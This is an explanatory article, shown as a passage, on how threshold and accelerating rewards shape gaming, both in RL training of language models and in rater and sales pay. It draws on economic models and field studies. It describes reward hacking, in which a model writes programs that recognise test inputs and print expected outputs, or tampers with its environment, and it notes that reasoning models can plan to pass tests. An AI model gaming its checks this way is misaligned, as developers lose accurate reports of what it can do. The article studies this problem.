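# Threshold and accelerating rewards in AI training and rater pay, and when they lead to gaming the measure

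## Measures, goals and the shapes a reward can take

A reward schedule is a rule that turns a score into a reward. Employers use such rules to set bonuses and commissions, and AI developers use them to train language models. The simplest schedule gives the same reward for every point of score. Two other kinds are common in both settings. Threshold schedules give nothing until the score crosses a set level, and accelerating schedules give more per point as the score rises. Economists have studied for decades how people respond to these schedules, but the question of how language models respond is newer.

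Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained language models to write programs. Every problem came with a set of tests, and in one version of the training a program received a reward of 1 if it passed all of them and 0 otherwise. A program that passed 19 of 20 tests received the same reward as one that did not run. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, hired 90 people through Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants, to pick the safer of two chatbot answers. Each person judged nine pairs, two of which were golden questions, meaning items with a known answer that an employer mixes into a rater's work to check its quality. Anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base pay, and everyone else received only the base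 pay.

### Goals, measures and gaming

The goal is what the designer or employer wants, which here is correct code from the model and nine careful judgements from the rater. The measure is the score that stands in for the goal and determines the reward. The model is scored on its test results, and the rater is scored on two of the nine questions, the golden questions. Gaming means raising the measure without serving the goal. A model can write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. A rater who can spot the golden questions can think hard about those two and click through the other seven.

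Reward hacking is a form of gaming in which a model in training finds and exploits a flaw in its reward. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes several mechanisms that go by this name: exploiting a learned reward, exploiting the visible tests, tampering with the environment where the code runs, and neglecting unmeasured aspects of quality. It warns against combining them into a single rate.

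According to Goodhart's law, when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The idea goes back to a 1975 article on monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart, but it is now usually quoted in Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), another survey, describes how this happens in AI training. Early on, high scores go with real quality. Reward hacking begins when further training shifts the model towards answers that score higher on the measure but meet the goal less well.

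In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of the problem. They call a measure unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the goal. They proved that, if an agent can distribute its choices in any way, a measure is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as the goal does, or if either the measure or the goal is constant, i.e. has the same value whatever the agent does. Practically any measure worth using can therefore be hacked in principle, and the interesting question is whether a particular agent reaches the flaw under a particular reward schedule.

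*Correlated Proxies* (2024) points to two difficulties in deciding when an agent has hacked its reward. First, if the measure never had anything to do with the goal, a bad outcome is just the result of a bad measure, and calling it hacking seems wrong. Second, an agent that does fairly well on the goal, though not as well as it could have, has not obviously hacked anything, so a definition needs some level below which performance on the goal counts as a failure.

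Under a pass/fail reward, a model may move from writing genuine attempts that fail the tests to writing programs that memorise them. It produces as much correct code as before, so the goal has not strictly suffered. But the measure has risen without any progress towards the goal, so this still counts as "gaming" in the sense above.

### Four schedules

The table shows the reward under four schedules for a score that runs from 0 to 100. The formulas are only illustrations, with the threshold and the cap both at 80.

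| Schedule | Rule in this example | Score 40 | Score 79 | Score 80 | Score 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 1 per point | 40 | 79 | 80 | 100 |
| Threshold | 100 at 80 or above, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Accelerating | score squared, divided by 100 | 16 | 62.4 | 64 | 100 |
| Capped | 1 per point up to 80, then no more | 40 | 79 | 80 | 80 |

A linear reward rises by the same amount for each additional point. A threshold reward (also called pass/fail, binary or all-or-nothing) gives the full amount at or above a set score and nothing below it. An accelerating reward rises by more with each additional point, as when a sales commission's rate increases with the amount sold. Economists call this a convex schedule. A capped reward stops rising above a set score.

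Incentives depend mostly on how much the reward changes between neighbouring scores. Going from 79 to 80 adds 1 under the linear and capped schedules, about 1.6 under the accelerating one, and 100 under the threshold. Going from 80 to 100 adds 20 under the linear schedule, 36 under the accelerating one, and nothing under the other two. A threshold therefore resembles an accelerating reward below the line, where low scores earn little or nothing, and a capped reward above it, where extra quality adds nothing.

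Both opening examples set the threshold at the top of the measure, requiring all tests to be passed or both golden questions to be answered correctly. The usual alternative is partial credit, which rewards results short of full success. Li and colleagues compared their pass/fail reward with a linear one equal to the share of tests passed, so that 7 tests out of 10 earned 0.7.

The unit the schedule applies to also matters. The coding reward is a threshold for each program, but over a thousand programs the total rises linearly with the number that pass every test. With a bonus for a rater who gets 80 out of 100 golden questions right, the threshold applies to the whole batch, so the 80th correct answer is worth far more than the 79th.

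### How a score changes a model

RL fine-tuning (RL stands for reinforcement learning) is further training of a language model that has already learned to write text and, usually, to follow instructions. The model in training goes by the name "policy", because one can see it as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Sample. The policy writes several answers to each prompt. Li and colleagues used 64 programming problems per round and 16 programs per problem, so 1,024 programs.
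2. Score. A checker of some kind gives each answer a number.
3. Compare. The algorithm sets each score against the others for the same prompt. If 4 programs out of 16 pass, the average reward is 0.25, and a passing program stands 0.75 above it while a failing one stands 0.25 below. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used algorithm built on this comparison.
4. Update. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely.

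The next round then begins with the slightly altered policy. Li and colleagues ran 768 rounds, or about 786,000 programs, per training run.

The number in the second step comes from one of two sources. For code, mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, developers use an automatic check, which runs the tests or compares the final answer with the known one. For other tasks, they use a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to give answers a numerical score. The rest of the loop is the same. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes RL as a very strong optimiser that extracts whatever increase in reward is available, and notes that it commonly produces answers that satisfy the checker without meeting the aim of the training.

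One standard precaution is the KL penalty, a charge in training for moving the policy away from the model it started from (the reference model). KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The quantity that training maximises becomes

score − β × KL(policy, reference)

where β sets the price of moving. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of the course that accompanies the book, derives the ideal policy under this charge. Take the probability the reference model gives to each answer, multiply it by e^(score/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.5, an answer that scores 1 gains a factor of e², about 7.4, over an answer that scores 0.

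With a pass/fail reward, every passing answer scores 1, so the probability of each is multiplied by the same factor. If the reference model wrote 99 honest passing programs for each one that passed by cheating the tests, the ideal policy would keep that ratio, though real training runs only approximate the ideal. Without the penalty, the reward does not preserve the ratio, because a policy that always passes by cheating earns as much as one that always passes honestly.

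Many developers now train without a KL penalty. Li and colleagues applied none, and Lambert lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large models from Chinese developers, among those trained without one. His team, training an agent to work in a computer terminal, found that a small penalty made collapses in training less severe but lowered the reward, and set β to zero. He also argues that automatic checks are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models, which reduces the need for the penalty. That comparison is plausible, but dropping the penalty makes training depend more on the quality of the checks.

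### From ratings to a reward model

Reward models are where the two kinds of agent meet. Nobody can write a test for which of two explanations is clearer, so developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model to the choices, most often with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links scores to choices. As Lambert sets it out in *Lecture 2*, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

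P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores assign high probability to the choices raters made. It can then score new answers that no one has read, and the policy learns from those scores.

The reward therefore reflects whatever the raters did. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe a rater as either judging an item carefully or flipping a coin, and cite reports of noise above 20% in many preference datasets. Suppose careful raters would prefer A to B 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of about 2.2. If raters judge only half of the items carefully and flip a coin on the rest, A wins 70% of the time. The reward model still ranks A first, but the gap that best fits the data falls to about 0.85.

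A rater who chooses at random favors no particular kind of answer, but one in a hurry might always choose the longer answer, because length is quick to see and longer answers are often better. Some of those choices will match the known answers to the golden questions. The reward model then learns to favor length, and the policy learns to write longer answers. Lambert lists verbosity, formatting habits and flattery of the user among the biases in preference data, and warns that they easily pass to the final model. Honest raters can introduce these biases too. It is unclear how much of the noise in real datasets comes from gaming. Liu, Wang and colleagues mention exhaustion and lack of expertise as ordinary causes, and people also disagree about which answer is better.

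Developers usually check a reward model by testing whether it predicts raters' choices on pairs it has not seen. This does not help much here, because a model that has learned the raters' shortcut will do well if the same raters also took that shortcut on the new pairs. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, calls this kind of accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

### Workers foresee the rule, policies are shaped by it

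A rater usually knows the pay rule before starting. The Prolific task description stated that the bonus depended on the check questions. Liu and colleagues model the situation as a game in which the company sets the contract first, and the rater sees it and then decides how much care to take. The rater weighs the expected pay against the effort, and may also dislike risk. Raters can make this decision before earning anything, so a change in the rule can change behaviour the same day.

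RL fine-tuning does not need such foresight. In the four steps, the policy doesn't need to have information about the schedule or want the reward. The schedule acts only through the samples, by making answers that scored well more likely. A way of cheating must therefore turn up in a sample to earn a reward, however large that reward would be, but it can do so even if it turns up rarely. If a model tries a trick in one program out of a thousand, and each round samples 1,024 programs, the trick appears about once a round. Each time it passes where most of the other attempts fail, the update makes the trick more likely.

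Effort also affects raters and policies differently. Care takes a rater time and attention, which is why economic models of pay include a term for effort. A policy loses no reward for the extra work of a longer or more careful answer unless the designer adds a penalty for it. So a prediction from economics about when people stop trying may not hold for models, and has to be derived again from the update rule.

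The contrast is less clear for models that reason in writing before they answer. Such a model can infer from the prompt that tests will decide its score and write a plan for passing them. This looks a lot like foresight, but the plan is part of the sample, and training makes that kind of planning more or less likely depending on how the answer scored.

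## How a threshold changes effort, risk-taking and gaming

Here, the threshold and linear schedules from the previous section apply to a rater's score on 100 golden questions. The threshold schedule pays a bonus of 100 for a score of 80 or above, and the linear schedule pays 1 per point. Unless stated otherwise, the rater is risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average pay.

### Effort near the line and far from it

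Scores depend partly on luck. Let the rater's score vary around an expected level m with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 10, so that about two batches in three land within 10 points of m. (For simplicity, scores can run past 100.) More care raises m. One more point of expected score is then worth

100 × φ((m − 80) / 10) / 10

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve.

| Expected score | Chance of the bonus | Value of one more point, threshold | Value of one more point, linear |
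| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.1% | 0.04 | 1 |
| 60 | 2% | 0.54 | 1 |
| 70 | 16% | 2.4 | 1 |
| 80 | 50% | 4.0 | 1 |
| 90 | 84% | 2.4 | 1 |
| 100 | 98% | 0.54 | 1 |

The threshold rewards effort more than linear pay does for anyone whose expected score lies between about 63 and 97. Outside that range it rewards effort less, and a rater at 50 has almost no reason to improve. So whether a threshold raises total effort depends on people's starting scores.

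The value of one more point also depends on the noise in the score. With a standard deviation of 5, one more point is worth 8.0 at an expected score of 80 but only 0.003 at 60. With a standard deviation of 20, it is worth 2.0 at 80 and 1.2 at 60. A longer, more reliable test has less noise, so it strengthens the incentive near the line and nearly removes it far from the line. This is a problem for an employer who wants both accurate scores and effort from everybody.

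Linear pay gives the same incentive at every point. Carroll and Meng (2016), in *Robust contracting with additive noise*, start from the idea that this makes linear pay reliable, and show that it can justify linear pay in a model where workers see their good or bad luck before choosing how hard to work. Under a threshold, by contrast, a rater who notices early that a batch is very hard may give up, and one who notices that it is very easy may relax.

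### Taking risks to pass

A rater can also change the spread of possible scores without changing the average. When the rater judges each item on its merits, the mistakes partly cancel out. Applying one rule throughout, such as always choosing the longer answer, makes the mistakes correlated, so the whole batch scores high or low depending on whether the rule suits it.

At an expected score of 70, increasing the standard deviation from 5 to 20 raises the chance of passing from 2% to 31%. At an expected score of 90, the same change lowers it from 98% to 69%. Taking more risk therefore helps people whose expected score is below the threshold and hurts those whose expected score is above it. Under linear pay, the spread of scores doesn't affect average pay, so a risk-neutral rater has no reason to change it.

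The gamble raises the rater's pay without helping the employer, and it hurts the employer if the harm from a bad batch outweighs the benefit of a good one. It isn't quite the same kind of gaming as faking points, because it leaves the average score unchanged.

### Gaming by exactly the gap

We can look at gaming alone by removing the noise and letting people add g gamed points with g²/2 units of effort. That effort might be the time they spend working out which questions are golden. The first gamed point takes 0.5 units and the tenth takes 9.5.

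Under linear pay of 1 per point, gaming by g points gives a gain of g − g²/2, which is largest at g = 1, so everybody games by 1 point, whatever their honest score. Under threshold pay, someone who is D points short games by exactly D points if D²/2 is less than 100, which holds for gaps up to about 14.1. People with honest scores between 66 and 80 therefore game their way to exactly 80, and nobody else games.

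The next table assumes that honest scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and adds the accelerating and capped schedules from the previous section.

| Schedule | Who games | Most that anyone games | Average gaming | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Everyone | 1 point | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Threshold | Honest scores of 66 to 80 | 14.1 points | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| Accelerating | Everyone, the top scorers most | 2.0 points | 1.0 | 0.7 |
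| Capped | Everyone below 80 | 1 point | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Average gaming is the same under the linear and threshold schedules, but the average cost is more than nine times as high under the threshold. The total cost is 50 when one person games by 10 points, but 5 when ten people game by 1 point each.

The averages are equal partly because this example assumes an even spread and a squared cost. If all honest scores lay between 60 and 80, average gaming under the threshold would be 5 points. If they all lay below 65, it would be zero. Under linear pay, it would be 1 point in both cases.

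Linear pay also costs the employer more, averaging 51 per person against 34 for the threshold. If the employer spent the same 51 on a threshold scheme, the bonus would be about 139 and average gaming would rise to about 1.4 points.

The threshold makes the measure less informative than linear pay does. Out of 100 people, 20 pass honestly and 14 pass by gaming, so about 41% of those who collect the bonus did not earn it. Under linear pay, everyone's score is 1 point too high, so the ranking stays the same.

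People can also close a gap through honest work. Suppose adding h honest points takes h²/2 in effort, the same as gaming h points. Under linear pay, everyone adds 1 honest point and 1 gamed point. Under the threshold, people up to 20 points short now reach the line, and each closes half the gap honestly and half by gaming. If honest points take twice as much effort as gamed ones, both schedules produce two gamed points for each honest one. In this version of the model, the shape of the reward determines who adds points and how many, and the relative effort determines what share of them are gamed.

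That result fails when gaming is all-or-nothing, as with a program that recognises the test inputs. A threshold then leads to more gaming than linear pay if the trick takes a lot of effort, and less if it takes little. Suppose the only trick available adds 15 points and takes 20 units of effort. It is never worthwhile under linear pay, but under the threshold it is worthwhile for anyone up to 15 points short. If the same trick takes 10 units, everyone uses it under linear pay, but under the threshold still only those up to 15 points short do.

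### Adding a chance of being caught

In the version where people can only game, suppose the employer has a 20% chance of catching anyone who games at all, and anyone caught loses all pay for the batch.

This changes little under the threshold. The bonus is now worth 80 on average to someone who games for it, so the largest gap worth closing falls from 14.1 points to 12.6, and average gaming falls from 1 point to 0.8. Under linear pay, gaming nearly disappears. A person gains most by adding 0.8 points, which brings in about 0.3 after costs but risks the pay for every honest point, so only people with honest scores below 1.6 still find it worthwhile. Even a 1% chance of being caught stops everyone with an honest score above 49.

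The difference arises because someone just short of a threshold has no pay to lose. An employer can reduce it by putting part of the base pay at risk too. Putting 50 of base pay at risk lowers the largest gap worth closing to 11.8 points, but this is still a weak deterrent.

With other kinds of checking, the threshold can lead to less gaming than linear pay. Suppose the employer always notices more than 5 gamed points and never notices fewer. Everyone on linear pay still games by 1 point, undetected. Under the threshold, only people within 5 points of the line can reach it by gaming without being caught, and average gaming drops to about 0.13 points. Which scheme produces less gaming therefore depends on whether the checks detect any amount of gaming or only large jumps.

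### What acceleration adds

Under the accelerating schedule, pay is the score squared, divided by 100. Two batches with scores of 100 and 0 earn 100 in total, while two batches with the same total score, split 50 and 50, earn 25 each, or 50 in total. Anyone who can move effort or results between batches therefore earns more by concentrating them in one.

The schedule also rewards risk. Average pay at an expected score of m, with standard deviation σ, is

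(m² + σ²) / 100

Raising the standard deviation from 5 to 20 adds 3.75 to average pay at every level of m. A threshold, in contrast, makes risk attractive only to people below it. It can also reward spreading points evenly. A rater on track to score 90 on one batch and 70 on the next would collect one bonus, but could collect two by shifting 10 points from the first batch to the second.

Many commission plans pay a higher rate per unit beyond a set level of sales. Kuhn and Yu (2021), in *Kinks as Goals*, point out that a step like this without a bonus should lead workers to avoid results right around it. Suppose pay rises from 1 per point to 2 per point at a score of 80, and adding points takes the same effort as before. People who stay below the step add 1 point, people who go past it add 2, and nobody finishes between 79.5 and 80.5. A bonus for reaching 80 would instead cause people to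 cluster at exactly 80. Economists can therefore look at where results fall to see which incentive workers are responding to.

### Why an employer might still choose a threshold

Despite the drawbacks described so far, a main argument for the threshold is that it can encourage effort for little pay. Suppose a rater scores 70 on average without trying and 90 with care, again with a standard deviation of 10, and would need at least 15 more in average pay to make the care worthwhile.

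Linear pay has to be 0.75 per point for the 20 extra points from care to earn the rater 15. The employer then pays 67.5 on average, mostly for points the rater would have scored anyway. With a threshold at 80, care raises the chance of passing from 16% to 84%. A bonus of 22 is then enough to make care worthwhile, and it costs the employer 18.5 on average.

In principle, the employer could keep linear pay and charge the rater 52.5 for the job, which would cut the net cost to 15, but workers seldom pay for the right to work. Economists call this constraint limited liability, meaning that pay can't fall below some floor, however bad the result. Oyer (2000), in *A Theory of Sales Quotas with Limited Liability and Rent Sharing*, showed that under this constraint and certain assumptions about salespeople's preferences and the distribution of sales, the best contract is a single bonus for meeting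 a quota. The results are similar when salespeople dislike risk. Kuhn and Yu explain that accelerating schedules save money because the employer doesn't have to pay for each additional sale when sales are low.

The employer could get much of that saving without a jump in pay. A commission of 0.78 for each point above a score of 60 would also make care worthwhile to the rater, and its average cost would be 23.5, only 5 more than the bonus.

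This argument is only about the wage bill. Training rewards cost a developer nothing, so the argument is no reason to prefer pass/fail rewards for a language model.

A separate argument for thresholds starts from loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. In *Binary Payment Schemes*, Herweg, Muller and Weinschenk (2010) assume that workers judge their pay against what they had expected. Because workers expect a range of possible payments, each additional pay level creates another way to be disappointed. Herweg and colleagues find that the extra levels reduce workers' expected well-being without adding much incentive, and that the best contract has only two levels of pay, even when the employer has a detailed measure of performance. Their 2008 working paper, *The Optimality of Simple Contracts*, describes this contract as a fixed bonus for performance above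 a threshold.

With the rater's linear pay of 0.75 per point, a paycheque falls short of another drawn from the same odds by 4.2 on average, counting zero when it does not fall short. With the bonus of 22, the average shortfall is 2.9. These figures leave out any effect of loss aversion on effort. The bonus's advantage is modest here, and it matters only for agents who feel disappointment.

Kuhn and Yu cite a 1985 finding by Basu and colleagues that accelerating pay is efficient when salespeople mind risk less as their income rises.

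### When workers can gamble

All of these savings depend on the assumption that workers can't do much to change the odds. In *Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent*, Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2020) drop that assumption and let workers freely add noise to their results, as long as the average stays the same.

Suppose the rater can see what score the batch is heading for and can then swap it for any gamble with the same average. Someone heading for 40 would miss the bonus, but can instead take a 50% chance of 80 and a 50% chance of 0, which is worth 50. Someone heading for 60 can take a 75% chance of 80, which is worth 75. With the best gamble, the rater expects 1.25 per point up to 80 and a flat 100 above it, so gambling turns the threshold into a capped linear schedule. Under the accelerating schedule, gambles between 0 and 100 make every score worth 1 per point on average, which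 is the same as linear pay.

This is like pulling a string tight over the top of the pay curve. Where the curve bends upward or jumps, the string runs straight across, and workers can earn the height of the string on average by gambling. In a 2018 draft of the paper, Barron and colleagues prove that the employer does at least as well by paying that height directly. They also show that the best contract for a risk-neutral worker with limited liability is linear. Capped pay does worse because pay for high results motivates effort most.

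When the rater can gamble freely, the chance of passing without care rises from 16% to 86%. With care, it is 99%. Care adds only 12.5 percentage points, so the bonus has to be 120 to justify a cost of 15, and the employer pays about 119 on average. Linear pay still costs 67.5. Freer gambling alone has made the threshold much more expensive than linear pay, when before it was much cheaper.

Most real cases fall between these extremes. If a rater who takes no care can only raise the standard deviation from 10 to 20, the bonus has to rise from 22 to 28, at an average cost of 23.7, so the threshold is still a good deal.

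Barron and colleagues treat the intermediate case, in which gambling has a cost for the worker. The best contract then accelerates somewhat, and can do so just enough that the gain from a gamble equals its cost. For example, if a spread of σ costs the worker σ²/100, the accelerating schedule in the worked model gives no reason to gamble. Barron and colleagues also find that the best contract for a risk-averse worker may flatten out at high results.

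If both sides are risk-neutral, the extra noise from gambling does not itself hurt the employer, but the employer does lose the added motivation that the upward bend in pay was meant to provide. Several contracts then do equally well. If the employer dislikes risk even slightly, linear pay becomes the single best choice.

Barron and colleagues show that moving results between periods is mathematically equivalent to gambling, because spending half the time at 100 and half at 0 has the same effect on pay as a coin flip between them. Salespeople do shift orders this way to suit their commission plans. Where possible, the employer can remedy this by paying only on the total at the end.

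### When the employer does not know what workers can do

*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1987) gives an older argument for linear pay. It studies a worker who acts continuously and can adjust along the way, and an employer who may base pay on the whole history of results. Under their assumptions, which include a worker whose dislike of risk does not change with wealth, the best contract depends only on the final total and is linear in it. In their interpretation, this is partly because a worker with many possible strategies can "undermine and exploit" a complicated schedule.

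Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, doubts that this interpretation explains their result. He attributes the result to the model's unchanging structure, in which the best incentive at each moment does not depend on what has happened so far. Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote that their model supported the case for robustness less effectively than they would have liked.

In Carroll's model, the employer knows some of the things a worker could do, suspects there are others, and judges each contract by the worst that could happen. Suppose the worker gets a third of output, and some known way of working would leave them with 400 after costs. The worker would choose an unknown method only if it also left them with at least 400. The employer keeps twice what the worker receives, so it is guaranteed at least 800 on average.

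A threshold can also guarantee the employer a minimum, but never a higher one than a share of output can. With a bonus of 400 for output of at least 1,200, the employer again always keeps at least twice what the worker receives. Suppose the known way of working produces 900 or 1,500 with equal chance and costs the worker 100. The worker expects 200 from the bonus, or 100 after costs, so the employer is guaranteed only 200. The employer gets that minimum if the worker uses an unforeseen, free method that produces exactly 1,200 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. With a third of output instead of the bonus, the worker would expect 400, or 300 after costs, and the employer would be guaranteed 600.

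This comparison is the idea behind Carroll's proof. For any contract, some straight line lies on or above it and keeps the same relation between the two sides' payoffs. The line pays the worker at least as much, so the worker's known options are worth at least as much, and the employer's guarantee is no lower.

The result depends on the employer not knowing all of the worker's options. Carroll notes that if the employer knew the worker had just two options, the best contract would usually pay only for the outcome that most strongly indicates the one that takes more effort. Similarly, Liu and colleagues find that whether two-level or linear pay is better for raters depends on whether they choose between fixed levels of care or can vary it by any amount. Linear pay is also best only among contracts the employer fixes in advance. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust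 Principal-Agent Problem*, shows that choosing at random between several linear contracts usually guarantees the employer more than Carroll's best single contract.

A more serious limit for AI training and rater pay is that Carroll's employer pays for output that is itself valuable. Scores from golden questions or a reward model aren't valuable in themselves, so if pay is linear in the measure, the guarantee covers the measure and not the goal. This is why everyone in the worked model still gamed by a point under linear pay. Linear pay protects an employer against gambles and unforeseen ways of producing real output, but not against faked output.

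### Work that nobody measures

A rater can game a score without faking anything, by neglecting whatever the score leaves out, such as the written explanation that goes with each choice. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multi-Task Principal-Agent Analyses*, examined jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. When tasks compete for the same attention, tying pay more closely to the measured ones draws effort away from the rest, and the best policy may be weak incentives or even a flat wage.

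Their analysis uses linear pay, but the worked model with noisy scores gives some idea of how a threshold would affect effort. In this example, the rater can use each unit of attention to add one point of score or one point of explanation, and takes enough pride in the explanations to value each point of them at 1.5. The rater works only on explanations if linear pay is 1 per point of score, and only on the score if it is 2. With threshold pay, the rater works on the score while it is between about 66 and 94, and on explanations otherwise.

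This is close to what an employer would want for a strong rater, since the threshold sets a minimum standard and, once it is met, gives the rater no reason to take attention away from other work. It is far from what the employer would want for a rater at 75, whose incentive to work on the measured task is more than three times as strong as under linear pay of 1.

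## Evidence from sales quotas and accelerating commissions

Much of the field evidence on threshold and accelerating pay comes from salespeople, because many of them work under one or both. Kuhn and Yu cite a 1976 survey in which 80% of firms paid bonuses to sales staff, a 1998 survey in which 72% did, and a 1989 survey in which 53% of sales plans had rising commission rates. The sales level at which a bonus or higher rate begins is usually called a quota.

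### Moving deals to the quarter that pays best

Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a leading enterprise software vendor that paid salespeople a higher commission rate as they sold more. Managerial Econ's blog post on the research, *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2019), gives some of the rates on a typical quarterly scale.

| Sales in the quarter | Commission rate |
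| --- | --- |
| $100,000 | 2% |
| $500,000 | 5% |
| $1 million | 8% |
| $8 million | 25% |

Suppose each rate applies to everything sold in the quarter, and a salesperson has two deals of $600,000. The commission is 5%, or $60,000 in total, if the deals close in separate quarters, and 8%, or $96,000, if they close in the same quarter. If the second customer will sign early only for another 10% off, the salesperson still earns $91,200. The vendor loses $60,000 in revenue and pays $31,200 more in commission than if the deals had closed in separate quarters.

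*The Cost of Comp Plans* (Kwak, 2014) describes Larkin's study of nearly 8,000 deals made by 412 salespeople over seven years. The average deal was worth about $350,000 after an average discount of over 30%, and about 75% of sales took place on the last day of a quarter. For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later, and estimated how much extra discount the salesperson gave to close it in the quarter that paid more. Salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal paid them more. This cost the vendor 6–8% of its revenue, which was about as much as it paid in commissions, according to Managerial Econ.

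The end-of-quarter rush is weak evidence by itself, because executives with quarterly targets may also push staff to close deals. But that pressure doesn't easily explain why prices varied with each salesperson's own commission. Larkin also checked whether the vendor was deliberately charging some customers less, and found that this did not explain the pattern.

The 6–8% covers only the cost of the mispricing and leaves out the scheme's other effects. Accelerating pay may have made people work harder. Kwak mentions Larkin's suggestion that it attracts overconfident salespeople, who work for top rates they are unlikely to reach. Managers defend such plans as a way to keep their best salespeople. Managerial Econ proposes a linear commission at a higher rate, with the firm and its staff sharing the savings. Kwak, who worked in the industry, guesses that an experienced sales force would see any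 new plan as a pay cut.

Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, found a similar cycle across manufacturing. Companies end their fiscal years in different months, so he could separate the effect of the fiscal year from ordinary seasonal changes. Sales were higher at the end of the fiscal year than in the middle, and lower at the beginning. This could happen if salespeople pulled orders forward to meet annual quotas, but also if they worked harder as the deadline approached and relaxed afterwards. Company accounts don't show salespeople's pay plans, so the link to quotas is an inference.

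### Loans approved to meet a monthly quota

A mortgage officer's work is closer to a rater's, since it consists of judgements whose quality may only become clear later. Tzioumis and Gee (2013), in *Nonlinear Incentives and Mortgage Officers' Decisions*, used daily output data from a US commercial bank that set its officers a minimum monthly quota. Output rose greatly towards the end of each month, partly because officers processed applications faster and partly because they approved some marginal ones. Borrowers who got their loans on the last working day of the month were more likely to fall behind on their payments. These worse loans suggest that some of the additional output came at the expense of quality, though the faster processing may simply have been harder work.

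*Financial Incentives and Loan Officer Behavior* (2019) examines a large international bank whose nonlinear pay scheme rewarded loan volume but also penalised poor performance. When officers were at risk of losing their bonuses, they looked for more new borrowers and monitored loans more. As in the US bank, they adjusted their behaviour most towards the end of the month. The two banks may differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the penalty, but it is consistent with the idea that a threshold does less harm when the measure includes quality.

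### Managers who can move the line

Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior*, studied 7,492 sales managers and 61,092 of their subordinates at 244 firms between 2008 and 2011, using records from an online service that calculates sales pay. Managers and subordinates both beat a quota by up to 5% nearly four times as often as they missed one by up to 5%.

This pattern could come from honest effort, from shifting sales between years, or from changing the quotas. Benson therefore looked for decisions that would help managers meet their own quotas but didn't serve the firm. A manager's result is mostly the team's total sales. Replacing a weak salesperson temporarily lowers that total, because a recruit typically needs 6 to 12 months to get up to speed. This gives managers who are close to meeting their quotas a reason to delay replacing weak salespeople.

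The table shows how many weak salespeople left per month in the last quarter of the fiscal year. Weak salespeople are those in the bottom 25% among people with the same job and length of service.

| Manager's position | Departures per month |
| --- | --- |
| Would miss the quota anyway | 18.6% |
| Would reach it only with this person's sales | 5.6% |
| Would reach it anyway | 22.2% |

Benson estimates that managers' interest in meeting their own quotas reduced departures among weak salespeople by 15% in the last quarter of the fiscal year. About a fifth of those departures happened at the start of the next fiscal year instead, and the rest did not happen.

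Managers could also lower their subordinates' quotas. Firms typically tell them to do so only for reasons outside the salesperson's control, but the reductions were more common when the manager was near quota. Benson attributes 13% of the reductions in the tenth and eleventh months of the fiscal year to managers being near quota. As in the worked model, salespeople far below quota have less incentive to sell, and lowering the quota restores it. But salespeople may come to expect the reductions and hold back effort.

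Benson measured the costs of quotas but not their benefits. Sales plan designers told him that quotas direct pay towards sales that take effort, since an account manager might get many renewals with little work. As remedies, he discusses removing the bonus for reaching the quota and keeping pay linear around it, or making it harder for salespeople to tell how far they are from the quota. Firms generally avoid opaque plans, however, because they hurt morale.

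### Higher sales despite gaming

Freeman, Huang and Li (2021), in *Non-linear Incentives, Worker Productivity, and Firm Profits*, studied a scheme that workers gamed but still seems to have benefited both them and their employer. A large Chinese insurance firm paid new agents a commission on life insurance, plus a monthly bonus that depended on how much commission they had earned. The agents had no base salary, according to the economists' summary on the economics site VoxEU. On 1 January 2015, the firm changed the thresholds and bonuses without warning. For agents in their first three months, the bonuses changed as follows (in yuan).

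| Monthly commission | Old bonus | New bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400–499 | 500 | 0 |
| 500–799 | 500 | 600 |
| 800–999 | 800 | 600 |
| 1,000–1,599 | 800 | 1,100 |
| 1,600–1,999 | 1,200 | 1,100 |
| 2,000–3,199 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| 3,200–3,999 | 1,600 | 1,500 |
| 4,000–7,999 | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| 8,000 or more | 1,600 | 3,500 |

This schedule has a series of thresholds but does not accelerate. An agent whose commission rises from 499 to 500 yuan more than doubles their income, but the bonus per yuan of commission is smaller at the higher thresholds (1.2 at 500 and about 0.44 at 8,000). Agents in their tenth to twelfth months, who had received no such bonuses before, also became eligible.

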